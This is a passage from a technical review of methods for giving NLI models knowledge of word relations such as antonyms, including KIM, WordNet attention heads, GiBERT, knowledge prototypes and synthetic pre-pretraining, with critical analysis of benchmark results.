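Every replacement word occurs in SNLI's training data, and half of them occur in about 150 or more examples, so unfamiliar vocabulary can't explain the errors. People also do better on this test than on SNLI, with an estimated accuracy of 94.1% compared with 87.7%.

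Three neural models of the time that started from GloVe vectors did much worse. The best of them, ESIM, fell from 87.9% accuracy on SNLI to 65.6%. The errors fit the old complaint that learning from context can give similar vectors to words with incompatible meanings. One model, which kept its GloVe vectors fixed, had an accuracy of 46.2% on contradictions when the two swapped words had a cosine similarity between 0.5 and 0.6, but only 20.2% when the similarity was above 0.9.

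ESIM adjusts its word vectors during training, so it can learn a word pair from labelled examples. It got 40.2% of the contradictions right when the training data had no contradiction with the same two words, 91.4% when it had five to nine, and 98.5% when it had a hundred or more. ESIM needs only a few examples to learn a pair, but it needs them for every pair, which Glockner and colleagues call a very inefficient way to learn about words.

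### Always answering "contradiction"

Breaking NLI has 7,164 contradictions, 982 entailments and 47 neutral pairs. A program that ignores the sentences and always answers "contradiction" would score 87.4%.

That beats the 85.8% scored by a simple rule that Glockner and colleagues wrote to test how well WordNet works on its own. The rule labels a pair "entailment" if the new word is a synonym or hypernym of the old one, "neutral" if it is a hyponym, and "contradiction" if the two are antonyms or share a hypernym at most two links up.

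The test is still informative because models trained on SNLI have the opposite habit. They tend to answer "entailment" when two sentences differ by only one word. ESIM got 99.7% of the synonym pairs right, which Glockner and colleagues attribute to the overlap between the sentences rather than to knowledge of synonyms. Breaking NLI exposes this habit very well, but it hardly exposes a model that treats every changed word as a contradiction, because such a model would get only about an eighth of the pairs wrong.

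A higher score can therefore mean that a model knows more opposites, or only that it answers "contradiction" more readily. Distinguishing the two requires checking whether the model still recognises the entailments. Glockner and colleagues warn against using the set for training or as the main test of inference.

### KIM: five numbers for every word pair

Chen, Ling and colleagues (2017), in *Neural Natural Language Inference Models Enhanced with External Knowledge*, added WordNet to ESIM to make KIM. ESIM, which isn't a transformer, reads each sentence word by word in both directions, aligns each word with the most relevant words in the other sentence, compares the aligned words and combines the comparisons into a label.

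For every pairing of a premise word with a hypothesis word, KIM's program takes five numbers from WordNet:

- **Synonymy** is 1 if the words share a synset.
- **Antonymy** is 1 if WordNet lists them as opposites.
- **Hypernymy** is 1 − *n*/8 if one word lies *n* links above the other, up to eight links. For *dog* and *canid* it is 0.875, and for *dog* and *carnivore* 0.75.
- **Hyponymy** is the same in the other direction.
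- **Co-hyponymy** is 1 if the words have the same hypernym but different synsets, as *dog* and *wolf* do.

In one SNLI pair that KIM gets right and ESIM gets wrong, the premise puts a person in a field of wheat and the hypothesis puts the person in a field of corn. *Wheat* and *corn* are both cereals, so their five numbers are (0, 0, 0, 0, 1). KIM uses them in three places:

1. **Alignment.** ESIM scores each word pair by the product of the two hidden states, and a softmax turns the scores into shares. Suppose *wheat* scores 3 with *field*, 2 with *corn* and 1 with *person*, and ignore the other words. The shares are 67%, 24% and 9%. KIM adds a bonus λ to any pair with a relation in WordNet. With λ = 1, the score for *corn* rises to 3, and the shares become 47%, 47% and 6%.
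2. **Comparison.** KIM multiplies the five numbers by the share, which gives (0, 0, 0, 0, 0.47), and adds them to what ESIM already computes from the two words' hidden states. From SNLI's labels, the network can learn that a matched co-hyponym usually means a contradiction.
3. **Combination.** When KIM merges the results for all the words, it can give more weight to words that have a WordNet relation.

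In the alignment step, *hot* and *cold* get the same bonus as *hot* and a synonym. Only the comparison step gives the model the type of relation, and adding WordNet there helped most. When Chen and colleagues trained on about 4,000 SNLI examples, ESIM scored 62.4%. Adding WordNet to a single step raised this to 66.6% for alignment, 63.4% for combination, and 70.3% for comparison. Adding it to all three raised it to 72.6%. With more training data, only the comparison step still brought a significant gain. Ten further WordNet relations, such as part and whole, did not improve accuracy.

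The benefit shrank from 10.2 points with 4,000 examples to 0.6 points with all of SNLI, where accuracy rose from 88.0% to 88.6%. On MNLI, accuracy rose from 76.8% to 77.2% on the matched set and from 75.8% to 76.4% on the mismatched set. The shrinking benefit on SNLI resembles the pattern in the pretraining studies, where word relations also seem to help most when a model has learned little from other data.

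MNLI's developers tagged a small set of examples by linguistic phenomenon, including antonyms. KIM and ESIM both scored 76.5% on the matched antonym examples. On the mismatched ones, KIM scored 75.0% and ESIM 70.0%, which Chen and colleagues call a significant improvement. But the mismatched scores would fit a group of 20 examples, in which case KIM answered one more correctly than ESIM.

### Where KIM's gain comes from

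On Breaking NLI, KIM scored 83.5%, compared with 65.6% for ESIM. Glockner and colleagues concluded that the test requires only knowledge of words. The table shows some of the 14 categories.

| Category | Pairs | ESIM | KIM | WordNet rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antonyms (*loves*, *dislikes*) | 1,147 | 70.4% | 86.5% | 95.5% |
| Antonyms from WordNet (*sitting*, *standing*) | 706 | 74.6% | 78.8% | 94.5% |
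| Nationalities | 755 | 35.9% | 73.5% | 78.5% |
| Countries | 613 | 25.4% | 70.8% | 100.0% |
| Drinks | 731 | 63.7% | 96.6% | 94.8% |
| Ordinal numbers | 663 | 21.0% | 56.6% | 40.7% |
| Colours | 699 | 96.1% | 98.3% | 98.7% |
| Planets | 60 | 3.3% | 5.0% | 100.0% |
| Synonyms | 894 | 99.7% | 92.1% | 70.5% |
| **All 14 categories** | 8,193 | 65.6% | 83.5% | 85.8% |

KIM answered about 1,480 more pairs correctly than ESIM, but only about 215 of these, or one in seven, are in the two antonym categories. Most of the rest involve co-hyponyms such as *Mexico* and *Peru* or *lemonade* and *beer*.

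KIM gained 16 points on the antonyms from the websites but only 4 on those from WordNet. The smaller gain is odd because KIM's antonymy number should be 1 for every WordNet pair. The plain rule got 94.5% of these pairs right, so the information was available, but KIM often failed to use it.

KIM also lost 7.6 points on synonyms, as expected of a model that has become more likely to answer "contradiction". If antonym and synonym pairs counted equally, ESIM would score 85.9% and KIM 87.8%. KIM is therefore slightly better than ESIM at distinguishing antonyms from synonyms, but most of its advantage on antonyms comes from the shift toward answering "contradiction".

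### Giving each relation its own attention head

KIM's additions fit only a model built like ESIM. Li and Sethy found a way to do something similar in any transformer. In each layer of a transformer, several attention heads work side by side. As in ESIM's alignment step, each head scores every pair of words and turns the scores into shares. Li and Sethy assigned each of WordNet's five main relations to one head. If two words have that relation, the head adds a fixed amount *b* to their score:

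share ∝ exp(score + *b* · *B*),

where *B* is 1 for related words and 0 for all others.

In the pair "There are two people inside" and "There are two people outside", if *inside* had equal scores with 20 tokens, each would get 5% of its attention. In tests on smaller models, *b* was 10, which multiplies the weight of *outside* in the antonym head by exp(10), or about 22,026. *Outside* would then get 22,026 / (22,026 + 19), or 99.9%, of the attention, so nearly all the information this head passes on for *inside* would be about *outside*. The other heads score the pair as usual. Since the antonym head does this only for antonyms, later layers can learn to associate its signal with the label "contradiction". KIM's alignment bonus is the same for every relation, so it doesn't distinguish antonyms from other related words.

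BERT has 12 heads per layer, so seven stayed unchanged. The best version of BERT used the offsets in the first three layers, and only between words from different sentences. The method adds no parameters.

The table gives results after training on SNLI. The last two columns show the share of Breaking NLI's entailments and contradictions that each model recognised.

| | SNLI | Breaking NLI | Entailments found | Contradictions found |
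|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small transformer | 87.4% | 48.2% | 98% | 41% |
| Small transformer with WordNet | 88.5% | 81.3% | 92% | 80% |
| BERT | 90.5% | 91.1% | 96% | 91% |
| BERT with WordNet | 90.1% | 94.1% | 97% | 94% |
| Always "contradiction" | | 87.4% | 0% | 100% |

(The small transformer and its WordNet version also differ in their number of layers, because Li and Sethy tuned each separately.)

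With WordNet, the small transformer, which started from GloVe vectors, found twice as many contradictions but scored 6 points lower on entailments. BERT without WordNet scored 10 points higher than the small transformer with it, and beat KIM (83.5%) and OpenAI's GPT (83.8%). BERT had evidently learned most of the word knowledge this test requires from pretraining on text.

WordNet still raised BERT's score by 3 points, or about 246 pairs. Li and Sethy note that the gain comes mainly from contradictions because the test is imbalanced. BERT found at least as large a share of the entailments as before, so it hadn't simply become more inclined to answer "contradiction". Its accuracy of 94.1% equals the estimated human accuracy. Li and Sethy don't break the result down by category, so it is unclear how many of the 246 pairs are antonyms.

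Extra labelled data gave much the same benefit as WordNet. When Li and Sethy fine-tuned BERT on MNLI as well as SNLI, it scored 93.2% without WordNet and 93.9% with it, and WordNet made little difference to its scores on SNLI and MNLI. Glockner and colleagues had also found that adding MNLI to the training data raised ESIM's score from 65.6% to 74.9%.

One disadvantage is that the model comes to depend on the lookup. Li and Sethy tested the small transformer with WordNet in only one of the two phases:

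| WordNet in fine-tuning | WordNet in use | SNLI | Breaking NLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 88.5% | 81.3% |
| Yes | No | 79.6% | 57.2% |
| No | Yes | 84.6% | 51.0% |
| No | No | 87.4% | 48.2% |

A model can't use the offsets unless it was trained with them, and a model trained with them performs badly when they are removed, even on ordinary SNLI pairs. BALAUR and LIBERT avoid this problem because they use WordNet only during pretraining.

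### What BERT and KIM each get right

In *Several Experiments on Investigating Pretraining and Knowledge-Enhanced Models for Natural Language Inference*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2019), several of whom had helped develop KIM, asked whether pretraining and WordNet supply the same knowledge. They tested BERT, GPT, KIM and ESIM on Breaking NLI and reported results for each label separately. The last column averages the other two, so the rarer label counts as much as the common one.

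| | Entailments found | Contradictions found | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESIM | 99.4% | 46.6% | 73.0% |
| GPT | 84.9% | 72.6% | 78.8% |
| KIM | 97.3% | 79.0% | 88.2% |
| BERT | 98.0% | 93.0% | 95.5% |
| Always "contradiction" | 0.0% | 100.0% | 50.0% |

On this fairer measure, KIM is clearly better than ESIM, and BERT is better than both. The figures work out to an overall accuracy of about 53% for ESIM, compared with the 65.6% that Glockner and colleagues measured, and about 93% for BERT, compared with Li and Sethy's 91.1%. The same kind of model can apparently score quite differently from one group's run to the next, and the two-point difference for BERT is a large part of the 3-point gain that Li and Sethy got from adding WordNet to it.

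BERT had also learned the direction of hypernyms. In 32 of the entailment pairs, the first sentence implies the second but not the reverse, as with *champagne* and *wine*. A model that knows the direction should stop predicting "entailment" when the two sentences are swapped, so its accuracy against the original labels should fall. BERT's fell by 96.9 points, KIM's by 78.1 and ESIM's by only 25, so ESIM had mostly been responding to sentence overlap.

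The group then used a much harder antonym test that other researchers had derived from MNLI. BERT got 56.1% right, KIM 49.1%, ESIM 32.0% and GPT 30.4%, while random guessing among the three labels would give about 33%. At least one of BERT and KIM was right on 65.2% of the pairs, which is the highest score possible by choosing between their answers for each pair.

Li and colleagues concluded that WordNet and pretraining complement each other, but any second model will be right in some cases where BERT is wrong. Combining BERT with ESIM, which has no WordNet knowledge, gave 61.6%, a gain of 5.5 points over BERT alone. Combining BERT with KIM gave a gain of 9.1 points, so the 3.6-point difference is a better estimate of what WordNet contributes. These figures assume a method that always picks the correct model's answer, and no such method exists. A second version of the test, with text from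 other sources, gave similar differences at lower scores.

Li and colleagues also looked at individual errors:

- **Only KIM right.** Most of these pairs depend on a relation that WordNet lists. One of them changes people sitting *inside* a café to people sitting *outside* it.
- **Only BERT right, because WordNet lacks the pair.** In one example, a *sun-lit* neighbourhood becomes a *moon-lit* one. BERT had learned enough about these words from text.
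- **Only BERT right, although WordNet has the pair.** For *South* and *North* Korean, KIM's alignment didn't give enough weight to the two words, so the relation had little influence on the answer. This may also explain some of KIM's errors on WordNet's own antonyms.

Some of the test's labels are also inconsistent. In a caption about a market stall selling onions, eggs and tomatoes, changing *tomatoes* to *pumpkins* counts as a contradiction, but changing it to *carrots* counts as neutral. The test has only 47 neutral pairs, so such cases make the scores for that label meaningless.

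### WN-BERT: WordNet vectors as extra words

KIM and the attention method of Li and Sethy both look up the relation between two words. Other methods give the model a vector for each word, computed from WordNet in advance. *Embedding WordNet knowledge for textual entailment* (2018) trained such vectors on word pairs in which one word entails the other, and its inference model did significantly better with them than with word2vec vectors. However, such pairs contain no opposites.

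Barbouch and colleagues extended the WordNet coverage of the path2vec and wnet2vec vectors, then combined them with BERT. They tried two designs, which they called external and internal.

The external design adds WordNet information only after BERT has processed the sentence. The researchers fine-tuned BERT on the task, averaged the WordNet vectors of the sentence's words, and joined this average to BERT's vector for the sentence. A small two-layer classifier then chose the label. The design handles only single sentences, so it can't do inference.

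In the internal design, the WordNet vectors enter BERT as if they were extra words. For example, "This is a nice orange" takes up seven positions in BERT's input, counting the start and end markers. The program appends WordNet vectors for *be* (the base form of *is*), *nice* and *orange*, which makes ten. BERT's attention can mix the word and WordNet vectors from the first layer on. In a sentence pair, each sentence's WordNet vectors follow it.

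The table gives averages over five runs on four GLUE tasks. The scores for grammaticality and similarity are correlations times 100, and the others are accuracies.

| | Film-review sentiment | Grammaticality | Sentence similarity | Inference (RTE) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 92.9 | 58.4 | 83.7 | 61.8 |
| Internal, path2vec | 92.9 | 56.7 | 83.0 | 59.4 |
| Internal, wnet2vec | 93.2 | 58.4 | 82.9 | 60.4 |
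| External, path2vec | 92.5 | 61.7 | not possible | not possible |
| External, wnet2vec | 92.5 | 61.0 | not possible | not possible |

The only clear gain was in judging grammar, as with LIBERT and SenseBERT. On the two tasks that compare sentences, where synonyms and antonyms should matter most, every WordNet version scored slightly below plain BERT. The inference scores varied by two or three points between runs, so WordNet probably made no difference on inference.

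The vectors may have failed because they don't encode which relation two words have. Path2vec's vectors reflect only distance in the network and leave out adjectives. According to Barbouch and colleagues, wnet2vec starts from a table with a 1 for any two linked words, so an antonym link counts the same as any other. BERT would have to work out from two similar vectors whether the words are synonyms or opposites, which is the problem WordNet was supposed to solve.

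Barbouch and colleagues suggest other reasons. WordNet lacks many words in the text, including negations, and some of these gaps can change a sentence's meaning. In 43.7% of lookups the program found more than one synset, and path2vec often picks the wrong one. They also note that BERT received the WordNet vectors only during fine-tuning, and that a complete version would include them in pretraining.

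The attention scores show that BERT used the vectors, but they did not always help. One film review says that if Melville is a great whale, "this film is canned tuna". The version with wnet2vec attended more to the WordNet vector for *tuna* than to any other position. Both internal versions misjudged the review in all five runs, while plain BERT got it right in two.

### GiBERT: adding adjusted vectors through a gate

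Vectors that already separate synonyms from antonyms avoid that problem. Peinelt, Rei and Liakata (2020), in *GiBERT*, gave BERT the counter-fitted vectors of Mrkšić and colleagues. GiBERT works in four steps:

1. BERT processes a sentence pair up to its sixth layer, which gives each token a hidden state *H* of 768 numbers.
2. A program looks up the counter-fitted vector of each word. If BERT has split a word such as *prompt* into two tokens, both get the same vector.
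3. A small trained layer converts this vector into a list *P* of 768 numbers between −1 and 1.
4. The new hidden state is

*H*′ = *H* + *g* · *P*,

where *g* is a list of 768 gate values, one for each position in the hidden state. BERT's remaining layers continue from *H*′.

The gate scales *P* down because the numbers in BERT's hidden states are small, usually between −0.1 and 0.1. If one of them is 0.08 and the matching number in *P* is −0.6, their sum without a gate is −0.52, which mostly reflects *P*. With a gate value of 0.05, the sum is 0.08 − 0.03 = 0.05. All gate values start at zero, so fine-tuning begins with an unchanged BERT and learns how much of *P* to add. On the dataset with the most uneven labels, the model failed by giving every pair the same label in 30% of runs without the gate and in none with it.

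Peinelt and colleagues tested this on five sets of text pairs. One contains possible paraphrases from news stories, and another contains possible duplicate questions from the website Quora. The other three come from a forum for people living in Qatar. In task A, the goal is to predict whether a comment answers a question in the same thread. In task B, it is to predict whether two questions mean the same thing, and in task C, whether a comment from another thread is relevant to a question.

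They also scored text pairs containing antonyms separately from those containing synonyms, which most studies of word relations don't do. A pair counts as containing antonyms if one text has a word and the other has its listed antonym. The figures are F1 scores on development data.

| | News | Quora | Forum A | Forum B | Forum C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Pairs with antonyms:** BERT | .81 | .87 | .77 | .75 | .46 |
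| GiBERT | .81 | .86 | .77 | .75 | .46 |
| **Pairs with synonyms:** BERT | .87 | .90 | .81 | .78 | .54 |
| GiBERT | .90 | .91 | .82 | .83 | .54 |
| **Pairs with neither:** BERT | .91 | .91 | .71 | .72 | .36 |
| GiBERT | .92 | .91 | .73 | .73 | .41 |

The score on pairs with synonyms rose from .87 to .90 for news and from .78 to .83 for forum questions. The score on pairs with antonyms didn't rise on any of the five datasets and fell slightly on Quora. Each score averages only two runs, so differences of .01 mean little.

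Some of the improvement has nothing to do with synonyms, since pairs without any listed relation also gained up to .05. Results from a second set of vectors, built from grammatical patterns in Wikipedia without any thesaurus or wordnet information, also support this. The figures below are F1 scores on the test data.

| | News | Quora | Forum A | Forum B | Forum C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | .876 | .902 | .704 | .473 | .268 |
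| With grammar-based vectors | .883 | .904 | .768 | .474 | .238 |
| With counter-fitted vectors | .884 | .907 | .780 | .511 | .256 |

GiBERT gained most on forum task A, where the grammar-based vectors also account for most of the gain. Task B is the only dataset where the counter-fitted vectors brought an improvement that the others didn't. It also has the most synonym pairs (31%) and the largest gain on them, so its result is the best evidence here that synonym knowledge helped.

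Peinelt and colleagues use an example from the forum to explain the lack of progress on antonyms. One person asks about a residency visa for his wife, and another asks how long it takes to get a family visa approved for her husband. Annotators judged the questions related, and BERT also classified them as related, but GiBERT did not. The list gives *husband* and *wife* as opposites, but the visa rules are the same whichever of them is applying.

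The tasks are also a poor test of whether a model recognizes opposites, since it has to judge whether two texts are related or equivalent, and a question about selling a car can be related to one about buying a car. Counter-fitted vectors might help more with antonyms on SNLI or MNLI, where the model has to find contradictions, but Peinelt and colleagues didn't test GiBERT on inference.

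## Turning formal knowledge into training examples

In 2022, Pielka and colleagues suggested using WordNet and GermaNet as sources of antonyms, and pretraining on simplified examples built from formal knowledge. A wordnet records only that *young* and *old* are opposites. A program can turn that record into two sentences that differ only in that word and label them a contradiction. The model then trains on sentence pairs, like those in an inference test, instead of isolated words. The idea came from image recognition, where it had worked well when photographs were scarce.

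### Informed pre-training on images

Informed pre-training is the name that von Rueden, Houben and colleagues (2022), in *Informed Pre-Training on Prior Knowledge*, gave to the image method. It has three steps:

1. Researchers convert formal knowledge into a few idealised examples, called knowledge prototypes. For traffic signs these were the clean symbols of the 43 signs. For handwritten digits they were drawings of graphs whose edges trace the shape of each digit. An equation can supply data points.
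2. A network with random parameters trains on the prototypes alone until its loss is almost zero. It has then memorised them. Memorising is usually a fault in training, but von Rueden and colleagues wanted it here because the prototypes contain no noise.
3. The same network trains on real data with the same settings.

They used either one prototype per class or 100 slightly rescaled, shifted or rotated variants of it. The table gives accuracy on test photographs of German traffic signs, averaged over ten runs. The columns show how many real photographs the network trained on in step 3.

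| Training before the real data | 74 | 592 | 4,710 | 37,890 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.6% | 65.0% | 59.0% | 94.8% |
| One symbol per sign | 19.9% | 69.8% | 62.2% | 95.1% |
| 100 variants of each symbol | 24.5% | 76.0% | 67.9% | 95.5% |
| One real photograph per sign | 18.2% | 65.4% | 61.6% | 94.9% |
| 100 variants of each photograph | 17.7% | 64.2% | 55.4% | 95.1% |
| Average image of each sign | 17.5% | 65.7% | 58.5% | 94.8% |

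(Accuracy falls between 592 and 4,710 photographs because the larger set consists of series of 30 shots of the same sign, so it shows fewer different scenes.)

With 592 photographs, under 2% of the data, the symbols raised accuracy by 11 points. With all the data, they raised it by 0.7 points, about as much as the results varied between runs. The last three rows are a kind of control that most of the wordnet studies lack. In these controls, the same amount of extra training on real or averaged photographs did almost nothing, so the gain came from the symbols.

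On handwritten digits, the controls account for more of the gain. Von Rueden and colleagues trained a network on digits from one source and tested it on digits from another. With 50 training images, accuracy was 41.7% without prototypes, 47.7% after training on variants of real digits (the control) and 56.0% after training on variants of the graph drawings. Varying images evidently helped even without the drawings, though the drawings helped more.

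Von Rueden and colleagues also tested a network pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. This comparison is the closest to the situation in language, where BERT has already trained on a great deal of text before anyone adds prototypes. With 592 traffic-sign photographs, the network reached 76.3%, and training it on the symbols first raised that to 85.5%. ImageNet seems to have helped through the network's early layers, which respond to simple visual features, and the symbols through its later layers, which represent something closer to the image's meaning. However, the ImageNet comparison has no control with extra real photographs, so it is weaker evidence than the table.

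None of these experiments involved language, and von Rueden and colleagues acknowledged that turning formal knowledge into prototypes might need more research in that area. The symbol for a stop sign resembles photographs of stop signs, so a single image shows the network most of what defines the class. A single sentence pair can't do that for contradiction. An example with *young* and *old* might teach a model that opposites in matching positions conflict, but not which other words are opposites. The model would have to learn those from pretraining or from further examples.

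### From an antonym link to a contradiction

Pielka, Schmidt and Sifa (2023), in *Generating Prototypes for Contradiction Detection Using Large Language Models and Linguistic Rules*, applied the idea to contradictions. They wanted a small dataset that condenses what is typical of each type of contradiction, so that small models such as BERT could learn the task cheaply. Their rule for antonyms starts from a premise in SNLI, for example "Two blond women are hugging one another":

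1. A parser marks each word's part of speech and its grammatical role.
2. A tool called SyntagNet chooses one synset for each word, based on the rest of the sentence.
3. The program looks up antonyms of the adjectives and nouns in WordNet. For *blond* it finds *brunet*.
4. It substitutes the antonym and gets the hypothesis "Two brunet women are hugging one another".

The second step improves on most of the pretraining methods, which accept every sense of a word or take the most common one. Similar rules produce contradictions from numbers ("Three blond women are hugging one another") and from negation ("Two blond women are not hugging one another").

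The rule works less well on a premise about a young girl at a table with a bowl on her head, where it produces a hypothesis beginning "A old girl". The article is wrong because the program doesn't adjust the words around the substitution. The noun is also a problem, since *girl* implies youth, and a person would have written "an old woman". Choosing the right sense of *young* doesn't prevent either error. Pielka and colleagues note such errors but think the data could still be useful for training.

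Substituting words would be grammatically harder in German. Replacing *Frau* with *Mann* in *eine blonde Frau* (a blond woman) requires changing all three words, to *ein blonder Mann*. GermaNet lists only base forms, so a program would need a separate tool to produce the endings.

The rule also skips verbs and adverbs, which make up about a quarter of the antonym pairs in Cao and colleagues' filtered WordNet list. It therefore can't produce a contradiction from *love* and *hate*.

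### Why an antonym doesn't always contradict

Even a grammatical substitution can produce a wrong label. "The shop sells hot drinks" and "The shop sells cold drinks" can both be true, because the adjectives may describe different drinks. One of the paper's examples has nearly the same problem. The premise describes women exercising, one of whom has a green mat, and the program changes *woman* to *man*. The two sentences conflict only if they are about the same person, and a man in the class could have a green mat too.

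Negation causes another kind of error. "The soup isn't hot" doesn't contradict "The soup isn't cold", because the soup could be lukewarm. Replacing *open* with *closed* in "The shop isn't open" does produce a contradiction, because a shop that isn't open is closed. *Hot* and *cold* have a middle ground and *open* and *closed* don't, but WordNet's antonym links don't record this difference.

Wrong labels matter more in informed pre-training than in ordinary training, because the network memorises the prototypes on the assumption that they are free of noise. That assumption is reasonable for the official symbol of a stop sign, but a model that memorised a few hundred automatically generated sentence pairs would also memorise their mistakes. People would have to check the pairs first, which is feasible at this scale and which Pielka and colleagues planned to do in later work.

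### Contradictions written by a language model

Many contradictions don't depend on a single pair of opposites. To generate these, Pielka and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-4 an SNLI premise and a description of one of the contradiction types that de Marneffe and colleagues defined in 2008, and asked for a hypothesis. When the premise described children smiling and waving at the camera, GPT-4 wrote that they were crying and ignoring the camera. The WordNet rule could not have produced this, because the conflicting words are verbs.

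In another setup they gave GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 only the description of a type and asked for both the premise and the hypothesis. Some results were good, such as a cat sleeping on the couch and a cat wide awake and running around. Others were grammatical but meaningless, such as a premise in which a man cooks pasta and a hypothesis in which the pasta cooks the man. GPT-4 was hardly better than GPT-3.5.

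They also had GPT-4 invent new types of contradiction, and they judged the examples reasonable. At least two of the printed ones are not contradictions. In the example of "temporal mismatch", one sentence says a film was released two months ago and the other says its actors are now filming the sequel. Both can be true. In the example of "causal mismatch", one sentence attributes weight loss to a healthy diet and the other to junk food. One of these claims is doubtful, but they don't exclude each other.

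### A dataset without a trained model

The dataset has about 3,000 sentence pairs:

| Source | Type | Pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Rules | Antonyms | 170 |
| Rules | Numbers | 165 |
| Rules | Negation | 165 |
| GPT-4, with an SNLI premise | Four other types | 500 |
| GPT models, without a premise | The same four types and new ones | 425 |
| SNLI | Pairs that don't contradict | 1,500 |

Antonyms account for 170 of the 1,425 contradictions (12%), a realistic proportion because it is close to their share in the collections of de Marneffe and colleagues. But 170 pairs can cover only a small part of the few thousand antonym pairs in WordNet.

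Pielka and colleagues presented the work as a vision paper and trained no model on the data. No later experiment seems to have used the data, although a small or obscure one may exist. There therefore seems to be no evidence on whether these examples reduce antonym errors.

The dataset's design might also teach a shortcut. All pairs that the program made by changing a single word are contradictions, while the pairs that don't contradict come from human writers, who usually change more. A model could learn that two nearly identical sentences always conflict, without learning anything about antonyms. It would then do well on Breaking NLI but fail when someone replaces a word with a synonym. Adding pairs like "The girl is sad" and "The girl is unhappy", labeled "no contradiction", would remove the shortcut, and WordNet could supply the synonyms.

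An older study, *AdvEntuRe* (Kang, Khot and colleagues, 2018), trained models on rule-generated examples, but not in a separate pretraining phase. It used small training sets of 5,000 to 10,000 inference pairs. A handful of rule templates generated further examples from large lexical resources, and these were combined with a generator that adjusts its examples based on the model's performance on them. Accuracy rose by 2.8% on a version of SNLI cut to 1% of its training data and by 4.7% on SciTail, a set of science questions recast as inference pairs.

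A single handwritten rule that negates sentences improved accuracy on SNLI's negation examples by 6.1%. This is encouraging for the 2022 proposal, because a simple rule improved results on the phenomenon it targeted. It also fits the traffic-sign results, since both methods helped when labelled data was scarce. But the rule concerns negation, and the two overall gains combine several components, so none of these results shows what antonyms contributed.

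### Formal derivations before text

In 2025 and 2026 several groups tried a more abstract version of the idea, called pre-pretraining, in which a new language model trains on artificial sequences before ordinary text. The sequences include nested brackets, sorting tasks and logical derivations. *Between Circuits and Chomsky* (2025) found that training on brackets first made the model better at predicting text and judging grammar, but that beyond a certain amount, more bracket training did harm.

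Derivations in formal logic come closest to the formal knowledge that Pielka and colleagues had in mind. Cheng, Aletras and Valentino (2026), in *Logic Before Language*, collected 247 rules of inference. One of them, known as Barbara, derives "all A are C" from "all A are B" and "all B are C". Their program generates training data as follows:

1. It picks a goal, such as "Q or P".
2. It finds a rule whose conclusion matches the goal and replaces the goal with that rule's premises. Here these are "if G then Q", "if F then P" and "G or F".
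3. It repeats this for the new formulas, up to ten times in all. The formulas left at the end become the premises of the whole derivation.
4. It makes five variants with different letters, so that the model can't rely on particular symbols.
5. It turns the derivation round, so that it runs from the premises to the goal, and makes one training example per step. The model receives the premises, the steps so far and the goal, and must predict the next step.

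The model was small, with 254 million parameters. After training it on about 2.6 billion tokens of derivations, Cheng and colleagues discarded its vectors for the logical symbols and its output layer, kept the transformer layers, and trained the whole model on about 100 billion tokens of educational web text. They compared it with models first trained on other artificial data or on none.

| First phase | Perplexity on text | Mean accuracy, 17 simple tasks |
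|---|---|---|
| None | 11.183 | 77.3% |
| Sorting and similar algorithms | 11.088 | 76.8% |
| Brackets | 11.074 | 80.3% |
| Logical derivations | 11.074 | 87.4% |

Training on logic first improved text prediction by about 1%, no more than training on brackets first did. All four models scored about the same on a grammar test. They differed much more on the 17 simple tasks, where the logic model reached 80% accuracy after 36 billion fewer tokens of text than the model without a first phase. The gains were clearest in changing word forms (*run* to *running*), reading comprehension and tasks that combine two operations, such as forming a plural and giving its first letter.

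This result is less reliable than it looks because the selection of tasks favours the method under test. The tasks come from a larger set in *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026), which was designed to track the order in which models acquire skills. Cheng and colleagues kept only the tasks on which at least one model with an artificial first phase reached 80%, so they would have dropped any task that only the ordinary model had mastered.

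Eight of the 17 tasks also have 20 examples or fewer, and one has a single example. If every task counts equally in the average, as seems likely, that one example is worth almost six points, while the logic model leads the next best by seven. The full training run used only one random seed.

None of the 17 tasks tests synonyms or antonyms. The closest are two sets of six questions that require the model to verify a claim. In one question, Ravi arrives after Mina but before Joel, and the model must reject the claim that Joel arrived before Mina. Answering correctly involves knowing that *before* and *after* are opposites, but six examples are far too few to measure that.

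The method also can't teach the meaning of particular words. The derivations contain letters instead of words, and Cheng and colleagues discard the letters' vectors before the model sees any text. Some of the rules describe relations that a wordnet records. Barbara, for example, is the reasoning that leads from *dog* through *canine* to *animal*. Other rules use statements of the form "all A are not B", which holds for *open* and *closed*. A model trained on these rules may learn what follows when two terms exclude each other, but it still has to learn from text or a wordnet that *open* and *closed* are such terms. The two kinds of knowledge could complement each other, but no one seems to have combined them.

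### Does the early material last?

Two larger studies reached different conclusions about whether an artificial first phase is worthwhile, and neither tested logical derivations. Yamaguchi, Inaba and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior*, trained models of up to 7 billion parameters, mostly using brackets for the first phase. In nine of twelve combinations of model size and text collection, the average score on ten benchmarks rose by at least 0.6 points. At 7 billion parameters, the average gain was 0.6 points. A control with a first phase of ordinary text stayed close to the baseline, so extra training steps don't explain the gains.

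Yamaguchi and colleagues attribute the gains to better retrieval of earlier material, since matching a closing bracket requires finding the right opening one. A task that only required remembering which symbols had appeared, without locating them, lowered the average score by 7.2 points. The models rarely became reliably better at grammar.

If they are right, brackets might help a model with one part of inference, finding the word in the premise that corresponds to a word in the hypothesis. They would not help with the other part, knowing how the two words are related, which is where WordNet had helped KIM most.

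Stern, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2026) reached a less favourable conclusion in *Rethinking Pre-pretraining*. They gave every model the same total computation and found that using part of it on artificial data never gave better text prediction than using all of it on text, even when the model had only 100 million tokens of text and had to repeat them. They also reproduced an earlier gain of 5.4% from artificial data, then changed the scale of the word vectors' random starting values. This change improved the model without artificial data by 9.0%, and the difference between the two models disappeared.

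Adding artificial data on top of the text budget still helped models trained on 50 or 100 million tokens of text, but not those trained on 1 billion. Both sets of results could be correct, because one study mainly measured benchmark scores and the other mainly measured text prediction. But Stern and colleagues give good reason to check the starting values before attributing a gain of a few per cent to formal knowledge.

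Their finding about forgetting matters most for knowledge prototypes. The models' performance on the artificial data began to decline as soon as training on text started. Performance on computer code declined in the same way when code was used in the first phase, even though most of its tokens also occur in ordinary text. Reserving 5% of every batch for the first-phase data prevented the decline but didn't significantly improve text prediction. LIBERT's alternating schedule is similar to this mixing of data.

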